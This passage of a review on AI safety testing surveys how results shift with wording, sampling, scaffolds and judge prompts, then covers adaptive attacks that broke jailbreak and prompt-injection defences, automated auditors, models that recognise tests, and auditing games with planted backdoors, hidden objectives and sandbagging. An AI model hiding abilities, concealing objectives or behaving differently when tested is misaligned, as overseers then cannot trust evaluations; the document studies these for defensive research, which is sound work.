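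The union of failures cannot shrink as testers add forms, so the method may seem to guarantee a high figure. In the noise-floor check, five repeats of the original wording added no failures, which partly answers this objection. Some requests also failed under more than one form. If the forms had failed independently, the unions would have been between 26% and 58%, instead of the observed 12% to 28%. But a union across ten forms is not comparable with one across five, and neither gives the rate at which ordinary users receive harmful answers. The union describes what someone would get by trying all five wordings of each request, so it is more relevant to misuse than to everyday use, for which the average rate is a better guide.

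On average, one form chosen at random revealed 53% of the failures found with all five, two revealed 73%, and three revealed 85%. The original wording alone revealed between 44% and 75%, depending on the model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that testers budget for about three forms, but warn that the five are not a sample from any defined population of wordings. Three of the four new forms came from the same translation software, and the final prompts were only in English and Chinese. A sixth form of a very different kind could reveal many new failures, and three forms would then cover much less than 85% of the total.

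Rewording a prompt can also change what it asks for. The judge found that 92% to 94% of the paraphrases and the two kinds of Chinese prompt kept the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions did. Some of DeepSeek-V3's improvement on indirect questions may therefore have come from prompts that no longer asked for anything harmful. This problem explains little of the union, however. When Zhou and colleagues counted only rewordings that kept the intent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's union fell from 27.8% to 25.9%. The same model judged both intent and harm, so an independent check would be useful.

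Rewording affected harmless requests too. For between 6% and 18% of 250 safe prompts that merely sound dangerous, the models answered the original wording but refused at least one other version. The models' refusals seem to depend on wording in general, and rewording does not always make their responses more harmful.

The five models are old by late 2026, and results like these date quickly. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which translating AdvBench requests into languages with little training data got past GPT-4's safeguards about 79% of the time. They attribute the difference from their own results partly to safer models and partly to the earlier study's lack of an intent check. Their experiment also used Chinese, which has plenty of training data, so it does not show that translation into rarer languages no longer works.

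*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested the abilities of somewhat newer models by applying typos, odd spacing, added punctuation, personas and paraphrases to standard benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. People and a model judge checked a sample of the changes and found that 99.8% kept the information needed to answer. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging word-level change lowered scores by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 running with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases lowered scores by only 0.4 points for Opus 4.5 but by 5.7 points for GPT-5. Among six open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), a single change altered the ranking 63% of the time.

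These figures probably overstate the effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they could not measure how much results vary when the wording stays the same, and they describe their estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound. Choosing the most damaging change from each group also favours changes that scored badly partly by chance. And a ranking of six models changes whenever two adjacent models swap places, which can easily happen if their scores are close.

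### Sampling

Other researchers have found a noise floor above zero. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave GPT-4o and three smaller open-weight models about 225 prompts from the AIR-BENCH safety benchmark. In a test meant to resemble ordinary benchmarking, each model answered each prompt three times at temperature zero, and 82% of the prompt-model pairs showed no failure. Broadwater then ran each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Models occasionally failed on some prompts that had seemed safe, even at temperature zero. Models with similar scores in the three-run test differed in failure rate by up to a factor of two.

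In a separate trial with one of the small models, Google's Gemma 3N, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero reduced the failure rate from 7.6% to 5.5%. The 5.5% rate does not by itself show that the model's behaviour was unstable, because the same prompts could have failed every time. Broadwater reports that models did switch between refusing and complying on some prompts, but does not say how many.

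A test that runs each prompt only a few times underestimates how many prompts can fail. A prompt with a 5% failure rate will pass three runs in a row 86% of the time, but a hundred in a row less than 1% of the time. Broadwater also concludes that tests with few samples systematically underestimate the risk of failure, but this cannot be true of the average failure rate if the runs are independent, as the analysis assumes, because the expected share of failures is the same in one run as in a hundred. Repetition therefore matters most for claims about a particular request. For an average across many requests, a tester with a fixed budget usually learns more from new prompts, since repeats of one prompt are not independent samples of the whole range.

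The studies also used different models, prompts and scoring categories. Zhou and colleagues counted only answers with useful harmful content, while Broadwater also counted incoherent answers and failures to refuse, and Larsen treated partial compliance as a separate verdict. A small change in the text can change the label of an answer near the border between two categories, so finer categories probably produce a higher noise floor. Testers therefore have to measure the noise floor for their own model, prompts and judge, and can't use one from another study.

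### Set-up

In late 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to compare testing methods for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but got different results. They traced the discrepancy to how their software extracted the final answer and how long they allowed responses to be. The Network's first finding was that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes."

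Every GSM8K problem has a single correct answer, so agreement should be easier on those answers than on whether a response is harmful. The Network's next exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), covered ten languages and examined whether results change with the language of the test. Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, lists subjective scoring, imperfect translation and the limits of automatic evaluation among the exercise's findings.

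The 2024 discrepancy prompted the LessWrong post's author to run a larger experiment, *Safety Under Scaffolding*. It was pre-registered, meaning that the predictions and planned analysis were made public before the results came in. Three of the five predictions about the direction of an effect were wrong. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, took four safety benchmarks in four set-ups. In one set-up the model received each question directly, and in each of the other three it worked through a different scaffold.

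| Set-up | Share of safe answers, averaged over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 75.9% |
| ReAct (one agent alternates between reasoning and acting) | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent (several agents work on the answer) | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce (a program splits the task, delegates the parts and combines the results) | 68.6% |

The map-reduce scaffold, which splits a task into parts, seemed to make models less safe by about 7 percentage points. But the author traced what reached the model and found that the scaffold had almost always dropped the multiple-choice options when it split the task. The model was answering an open question, while the scoring software still checked for A, B or C. A version of the scaffold that kept the options recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss. The original comparison had changed both the scaffold and the answer format, and most of the difference came from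 the format.

A second pre-registered experiment tested the format directly by giving five models the same questions with and without answer options.

| Benchmark | With answer options | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
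| Recall of facts about AI, as a control | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge), as a control | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Scores on the two controls stayed level or fell, which is evidence against the idea that safety scores were higher simply because open answers are easier to pass. But the two formats may still measure partly different things, because a model that has to choose between two people in a BBQ question may reveal a bias that it can avoid stating in a free answer. A developer that reports "83% safe" or "99% safe" therefore needs to name the format and explain why it resembles the intended use. According to the LessWrong post, none of the major model cards its author reviewed gave the format.

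Averages can also hide opposite effects on different models. All three scaffolds slightly improved the average sycophancy score, by 2.1 to 2.5 points. But under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. A company that chose a scaffold based on the average could have made its own model much more sycophantic. Even an instruction meant to help can do harm. When the scaffold's prompts told models to check their answers for bias, their BBQ scores got worse, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral.

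One weakness of the study is that its author built the software with Opus 4.6, which then ranked as the safest model, although the main conclusions hold without it. Another is that the benchmarks measure fairly mild problems. Tests for more serious risks often use open-ended scenarios already, so this format effect may not apply to them.

Developers usually test through an API, the interface that lets one program call another, while most people use a chat website. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared the two for GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for ChatGPT users without an account. They sampled 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, another multiple-choice safety benchmark, and asked each one three times through each interface, with and without web search. Without search, the website was 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points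 less accurate than the API. With search, accuracy fell in both interfaces, but on SafetyBench the website was more accurate than the API (84.4% versus 80.6%).

Encarnación and colleagues tested whether the interface affected answers by comparing runs across interfaces with repeated runs on the same one. On BBQ without search, two runs through the API gave different answers 8.9% of the time, two runs on the website 10%, and one run from each 13%. The pattern was the same in all four combinations of benchmark and search setting, so the interface made a real but modest difference. Two runs on the less consistent interface disagreed at least three quarters as often as one run from each. A tester who ran each question only once in each interface would probably attribute a lot of chance variation to the interface.

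The model refused to answer only six times, on four of the BBQ questions. It was inconsistent, refusing three of those questions in only one of three runs. The audit covered one company's model and anonymous users, so its numbers may not apply elsewhere. But it shows that we can't assume a result from an API applies to the chat website unless someone has compared the two.

### Scoring

All these experiments depend on a judge, but testers seldom vary the judge's instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one answer from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same answers under twelve different prompts. The judge had to either assess each claim in an answer separately or give one overall verdict, and it was either given an expert persona or not. Zhang wrote three prompts for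 each of the four combinations, all with the same definition of harm.

| Model | Lowest harmful rate under any judge prompt | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Suppose a developer had promised to release DeepSeek V3 only if its harmful rate was below 20%. The same answers would pass under three of the twelve judge prompts and fail under nine. Most of the variation came from differences in wording between prompts that used the same method, and little came from the method itself. Rewording alone moved DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20.1 points. The third wording for each method was usually the strictest. Among the prompts that gave the judge a persona, that wording called it a "seasoned content safety specialist", while another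 called it a "senior AI safety evaluator".

The instability was concentrated in copyright requests. Their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points across the prompts, while no other category's moved by more than 5.4. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so a swing of that size shifts the overall rate by about 10 points, which is most of the difference between the strictest and the most lenient prompt. Larsen also found that copyright verdicts were the least stable. Reporting copyright separately would probably give a much steadier figure for the remaining harms, though some of the other categories contain few requests.

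Zhang shows that the prompts produce different verdicts but not which verdicts are right, because no person labelled the answers. Zhou and colleagues had a person label 185 of their responses. That person's verdicts on harm agreed closely with the judge's, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But their judge was also Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Zhang's results suggest that the check supports only the prompt they used, not the model as a judge in general. Because only one person labelled the responses, it is also uncertain how often other people would have given the same labels.

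Zhang also tried different judge models. GLM-5 labelled 14.2% of answers harmful, compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in that experiment GLM-5 received all of the third prompt versions, which had been the strictest even when Claude used them, so the difference may come partly from the prompts.

Simpler judges can do worse. Zhou and colleagues also tried a program that searches for fixed phrases. It labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe, missing most of the harmful ones. In the scaffolding study, an error in the code that extracted multiple-choice answers produced a false 48-point gap on one benchmark. According to the LessWrong post, the scores looked normal enough that only comparing them by hand with the raw responses would have exposed the error.

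### Which comparisons survive a single condition

Despite these findings, recent benchmarks still often run each model once. The benchmark *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) gave ten models 430 tasks built around software vulnerabilities. For each task, a model had to find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept that triggers it, and write an exploit that uses it for an attack. Each model received 1,290 requests and ran once on each. Saebo and colleagues say they used single runs because their resources were limited, and argue that averaging over so many tasks reduces the influence of any one random output.

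That protects reasonably well against chance, but not against an error that every task shares, as a smaller experiment by Saebo and colleagues illustrates. On 50 of the tasks, they added a sentence about who was asking. When the user claimed to be working on a lab assignment, GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to 20.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but it helped with only 37.0% of safe ones, down from 53.4%. Three other models hardly changed. Some recent models are therefore still sensitive to wording, although the degree now varies greatly from model to model.

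Some differences in the benchmark's results are too large for random variation to plausibly explain. Five of the seven closed models refused all 860 requests for a proof of concept or an exploit, while none of the three open-weight models refused more than 10 of its 1,290 requests. The cause of this gap is less clear, because providers' filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' recorded refusals. The comparison is therefore mainly between systems with and without strong safeguards, and it could change as soon as a provider adjusts a filter. By contrast, the single run gives no basis for ranking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.555 and 0.554 on the benchmark's main measure of refusal.

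The same distinction holds for the judge prompts. DeepSeek V3's lowest harmful rate, 13.3%, is more than twice GPT-4.1's highest, so any of the twelve prompts would have given DeepSeek V3 the higher rate. When Zhang resampled the requests, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the prompt in 84% of the resamples. On BBQ, the models were up to 8.4 points apart with answer options but less than 2.5 points apart without them. A comparison under one condition is therefore fairly reliable when the gap is much larger than the shifts that other reasonable conditions produce. Testers can know the size of those shifts only if someone has measured them on similar models and tasks.

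Finding no significant difference between two conditions does not establish that they are equally safe, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. *Safety Under Scaffolding* set a margin of 2 percentage points in advance and checked whether the data ruled out a larger difference. On average, the data did so for the multi-agent set-up compared with direct questioning. A developer could run the same check after changing a system prompt, but would need to check each model and each safety property separately, because averages can hide changes in opposite directions.

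An overall safety ranking is harder to defend, because the order of the models in the scaffolding study reversed from one benchmark to another. The LessWrong post concludes that no combined safety score from these data is reliable. The estimated reliability was zero, but with only six models and four benchmarks, the 95% interval reached 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The data therefore do not support a combined score, but they do not rule out a reliable one.

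A test under a single condition gives the least support to claims about individual requests. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o had the lowest failure rate on the original wording, passing 350 of the 370 requests. However, 26 of those 350 produced an unsafe answer in the other four forms. The researchers fixed all four forms in advance, whereas an attacker can choose each new wording after reading the last refusal.

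## Adaptive search for rare and worst-case failures

An attacker who reads each refusal before writing the next request is doing adaptive testing, in which earlier results decide the next input. In the experiments on wording and set-up, researchers chose the inputs beforehand, so the share of failures showed how a model typically behaves on inputs of that kind. An adaptive search can't show this, because the tester keeps moving towards inputs that seem to cause failures. A tester who provokes 12 failures from the invoice agent in 40 attempts learns that these failures are possible and how much work it took to find them, but can't conclude that the agent fails in 30% of jobs.

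The method a developer needs depends on the claim. Testers can check the claim "The agent strays in fewer than one ordinary job in a thousand" with a sample of ordinary jobs. "Nobody who can put a file in the folder can make the agent send its contents elsewhere" is a claim about the most effective file anyone could write, so testers must search for that file. Some claims fit neither method well. A developer whose model answers a billion requests a day may want to know whether any ordinary user will get a dangerous answer. A feasible sample is too small to show this, and a search may find failures so contrived that no ordinary user would encounter them.

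### Defences that passed fixed tests

The history of image classifiers gives reason to doubt fixed tests. Researchers found that slight changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and many proposed defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Attacker Moves Second* that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered images. Training a classifier on a fixed collection of altered images did not protect it against new ones. Only training that generated new attacks as the classifier learned gave meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

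Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers who test language models have overlooked this lesson. They examined 12 defences against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce harmful content, and prompt injections, in which someone else's text diverts a model from the user's task. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed set of known attacks or an automated search that used little computing power. For each defence, they chose an attack method they expected to work, adapted it and used a lot of computing power to run it. They also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

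| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters on inputs or outputs | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% for one when the attacker knew the method; the other failed in every case |

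Two of the prompting defences had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, and one of the specially trained models had let through 2%. That trained model let through 96% of adaptive attacks. In Mayo's terms, the fixed test was not severe, because a defence with serious weaknesses could easily pass it.

These results show that successful attacks exist, but not how hard it would be for an ordinary attacker to discover them. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with ample computing power, and their search against the filters had access to each filter's confidence score. They did not choose the 12 defences at random, and they used different benchmarks for different defences, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the defences or predict how many others would be broken. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so a lenient judge is unlikely to explain the results. They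 consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

Testers cannot show that such a defence is unbreakable, except within the small regions that randomized smoothing can certify. According to Nasr and colleagues, the most testers can do is try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

### Estimating a rate without waiting for failures

Failures can also be rare because a model's answers to the same request vary by chance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once at temperature zero, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one answer that the judge labeled harmful. The 74.0% figure depends on the judge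 being very accurate. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests will get at least one flag even if every answer is harmless.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an established statistical method for rare events. It works in three steps.

1. The evaluators make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal calculations so that harmful answers become more common.
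2. They draw answers from the copy, and a judge labels each one.
3. They give each harmful answer a weight, which is the probability that the original model would produce exactly that text divided by the probability that the copy would. Harmless answers count as zero. The average over all the answers estimates the original model's failure rate on that request.

Suppose the copy gives 500 answers and 250 are harmful. If each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original, its weight is 1/5,000, or 0.0002. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original is then 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, sampling the original model 500 times would have less than a 5% chance of producing even one harmful answer.

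Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match direct counts from 10,000 answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples can be enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. They compared the two only for requests where the direct count had found some harm, so much lower estimates are unconfirmed. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, they estimated a rate of 5 in a trillion, which would take hundreds of billions of answers to check directly.

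The method relies on the copy misbehaving in the same ways as the original. Suppose half of the original's harmful answers are of a kind the copy almost never gives. A sample of 500 will probably contain none of them, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the copy close to the original, and in theory the estimate is correct on average over many repetitions. But the estimate from a single run can still be far too low, with no sign that it is wrong. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering.

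Each estimate applies to one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get past the safeguards. For one request, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

### Forecasting the worst of many requests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely the worst request is to produce an unwanted behaviour when a model receives far more requests than the evaluators tested. Jones and colleagues start with the probability that each test request produces the behaviour, which may be tiny but is rarely exactly zero. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest of these probabilities should rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability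 that only one request in *n* exceeds, then −log *Q*(*n*) should shrink by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the tenth-riskiest has a one in a million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a dangerous answer and the riskiest has a one in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The tenth-riskiest of 1,000 is roughly equivalent to the worst of 100, so a tenfold increase in *n* has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000. That last request would produce the dangerous answer about once in 60 tries, although the evaluators may never have seen such an answer.

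When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability of a dangerous answer among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of misuse cases. Over all test sizes, this share was 72%, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. In most of these experiments, the "dangerous answer" was one specific sentence. Its probability takes little compute to calculate, but a model could give the same information in many other ways.

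The forecast assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same source. Jones and colleagues generated both with the same prompt to a Claude model, so they did not test what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt. They also extended forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking larger extensions would have cost too much.

Importance sampling and forecasting both need fewer samples than passive testing, but only by adding assumptions. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate and requires only independent trials from the right source and a reliable judge. Importance sampling needs fewer answers per request, but a low estimate is not an upper bound if the copy misses some kinds of harm. Forecasting needs fewer requests, but it assumes a shape for a part of the curve that nobody has observed. For example, a backdoor that only a secret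 signature can open would not show up among the ten riskiest test requests, so the forecast would look reassuring.

The savings can also be smaller than they seem. When Jones and colleagues counted any answer with useful instructions as dangerous, they had to sample each request at least 100 times, so 1,000 requests would take at least 100,000 answers. Both methods are probably more useful as warnings than as reassurance, because testers can investigate a high estimate directly, while a low one depends on assumptions that the same data cannot confirm.

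### Automated auditors

Evaluators increasingly use language models to think of situations to test. In Anthropic's tool Petri, one model, the auditor, tests another, the target. The auditor starts from a short scenario description and can back up and try a different approach after seeing the target's response. Anthropic says the tests are conversations of many turns with simulated users and tools, which Petri then scores and summarises. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

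Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version of Petri with 181 scenarios. Two auditor models each ran every scenario once per target, and three judge models scored the 362 transcripts for each target. Anthropic rewrote scenarios to make them more realistic and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise implausible messages, so that targets would be less likely to recognise a test. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced the rate at which targets showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%.

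The extra realism made some results harder to interpret. Several targets took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for, but when Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it now appeared later and among more routine material. Like the invoice agent in its first test, these models passed because nothing tempted them. Anthropic also warns that the absolute scores mean little, since they depend on how many scenarios could bring out each behaviour, and that the scores are better suited to comparing models. Anthropic does not report testing Petri 2.0 on models with known flaws.

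Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. According to Anthropic, an add-on called Dish can run tests with the target's real system prompt and scaffold. This addresses part of the gap between test conditions and real use.

Petri 3.0 also incorporates Bloom, a tool for measuring how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. As *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) explains, a researcher first describes the behaviour. Models then work out what to look for, write scenarios, act them out with the target model and score each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Because the models try to elicit the behaviour, this share does not measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

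Gupta and colleagues validated Bloom by using system prompts to give Claude models ten quirks, such as flattery, and comparing each altered model with the same model without the instruction. Bloom separated the two for every quirk except self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. Of the models tested as judges, Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with human scores on 40 transcripts, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gupta and colleagues note that they had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying Opus 4.1's mistakes.

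This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour someone has described, but much weaker evidence that it can find an unknown one, because Gupta and colleagues gave it the same descriptions they had used to create the quirks. The result also depended on the auditor model. One quirk made a model increasingly upbeat over a conversation. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the quirky and ordinary models differed by only about one point on this trait, compared with about six points with other auditors. A team that used only GPT-5 could easily have concluded that the quirk was absent.

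### Stopping and changing course at will

People who search adaptively also tend to decide when to stop as they go. This makes ordinary statistical tests unreliable, because they assume a fixed plan. A tester who checks for a significant result after every answer, and stops once one appears, will eventually report a failure in a model that has none.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that stays valid however the auditor chooses inputs and whenever the auditor stops. It defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a stated share of all inputs and on which the system's average score falls below a stated threshold. The method tests the hypothesis that the system has no failure mode against the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will settle on one within a budget of *m* observations.

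The auditor tests the first hypothesis by betting against it with imaginary money, starting with a stake of 1. Suppose the threshold is 90% correct, and the auditor bets that the system is right only 70% of the time on some group of inputs. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the system is right exactly 90% of the time, these gains and losses cancel out on average, and if it does better, the auditor tends to lose. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, even if the auditor switches groups after every answer. An auditor who reaches 20 can stop and report a failure mode with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. With these numbers, four wrong answers out of nine are enough to reach 20.

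Passing the system takes longer. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that before the auditor has spent the budget, no valid procedure can correctly pass a system with a probability above its permitted error rate. This is because an auditor who has found nothing so far might still find a failure mode with the next observation. Once the budget is spent, the auditor starts a new bet in the system's favour. If the auditor bets that the system is right 98% of the time, each right answer multiplies the stake by only 1.09, so reaching 20 takes 36 right answers in a row.

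Even then, a pass is mainly evidence about the auditor. Strictly, it means that when the budget ran out, the auditor was still choosing at least some groups on which the system met the threshold. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that a pass shows the absence of failure modes only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find one whenever one exists, and only as the budget becomes very large. In their simulations, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a failure mode, while an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could expose it with 15 to 25 observations.

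They also audited a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the audit's 83% threshold, but its agreement by category ranged from 58% to 100%. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories, yet it increasingly chose inputs from the weak ones and detected that the system was not robust despite its acceptable average. But the experiments counted only failure modes that covered at least 5% of inputs, so the method suits broad weaknesses much better than the one-in-a-million failures that Jones and colleagues try to forecast.

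### When finding nothing is evidence of safety

An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence of safety when the search has a higher detection rate. Nasr and colleagues provide a rough estimate of one such rate. Their automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of defences and scenarios, all of which people eventually broke. If a search has a 69% chance of exposing a weak defence and never raises a false alarm, then by Kaur's arithmetic for positive controls, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the defence is sound by 1/0.31, or about three. That is useful evidence, but it would not justify much confidence in a defence whose odds were poor to begin with.

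The detection rate also depends on the budget, so testers need to state the budget and measure the rate with the same one. The budget includes the number of attempts and the attackers' skill, time, computing power and knowledge of the defence. The more than 500 human attackers in the competition collectively succeeded in every case, and their number may explain part of their advantage over the automated search. A company that hires three people for a day can't claim that group's detection rate. Testers should also set the budget in advance and use all of it before they report that they found nothing, for the reason Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove.

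A second search can strengthen the evidence if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Running the same program again may fail in the same way. GPT-5, for example, would probably have missed the upbeat quirk in Bloom a second time. The second search should be run by people or tools that work differently and, as in any second trial, have not seen the earlier attempts.

Suppose two such teams each spend five days trying to make the invoice agent send files out of its folder. They know all of its safeguards, and in earlier five-day trials each team broke 9 out of 10 agents with a known weakness. If neither succeeds, the company has fairly strong evidence that the agent has no weakness of that kind that they could find in five days. It has learned much less about what an attacker could do in three months.

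## Models with a known hidden flaw and models that recognise tests

Researchers can make positive controls by training a flaw into models. In an auditing game, they give the models to other people, or to an AI agent, who must find the flaw without being told what it is. Because the researchers know which models are flawed, they can count how many flawed models pass. They can't do this with ordinary models, because nobody knows for certain whether an ordinary model that passes has a flaw that the test missed.

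In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) review earlier work on models with known hidden flaws. The models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) had a backdoor that changed their behaviour when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and the backdoor persisted through safety training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four human teams examined a model that exploited flaws in how it was scored during training and had learned to conceal this. Three of the teams found the hidden objective. Exercises like this are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't take part again.

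### Finding a planted behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned one model at a time and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

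The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with its best tool. That tool used another model to write many plain-text openings, outside the usual chat format, for the target to continue. Tools for reading the target's internal calculations helped less.

The way the researchers planted the behaviour affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tool did. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger training, although the 14 behaviours were the same. By Kaur's arithmetic for positive controls, when a search with a 22% detection rate finds nothing, the odds that the model is sound rise by a factor of only 1.3, even if the search never raises a false alarm.

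A real tester would learn less than these percentages suggest, because they would have ten guesses without knowing which, if any, was right. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often the investigator would report a flaw in a model that has none. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, and a stronger investigator might do better.

Changing the search method often helped much more than repeating the same search could have. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a user discussed specific legislation. In one group of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 15 of 16 when it could also use automated prefilling, in which a tester writes the beginning of the target's answer and lets the target continue. If those rates are accurate, the investigator would need about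 43 independent runs with chat alone to have the same chance of finding the behaviour as in one run with prefilling.

The models that praised Anthropic researchers behaved normally with everyone else, so a tester who never claimed to work at Anthropic would see nothing unusual, however many questions they asked. The investigator rarely found this behaviour by chatting, but succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with a tool that made the target model write the user's side of the conversation. The invented users often said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator learned which condition to vary.

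### Finding a hidden ability

A model that hides an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to catch because its failure looks the same as a real lack of ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, tested whether evaluators can recognise it. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless their input had a particular feature, which served as a password. The other three did not sandbag, but two of these had odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, meant to mislead the testers.

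The testing team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and measure internal signs of deception. It then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every other model, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

| Model | Truth | Testers' probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
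|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
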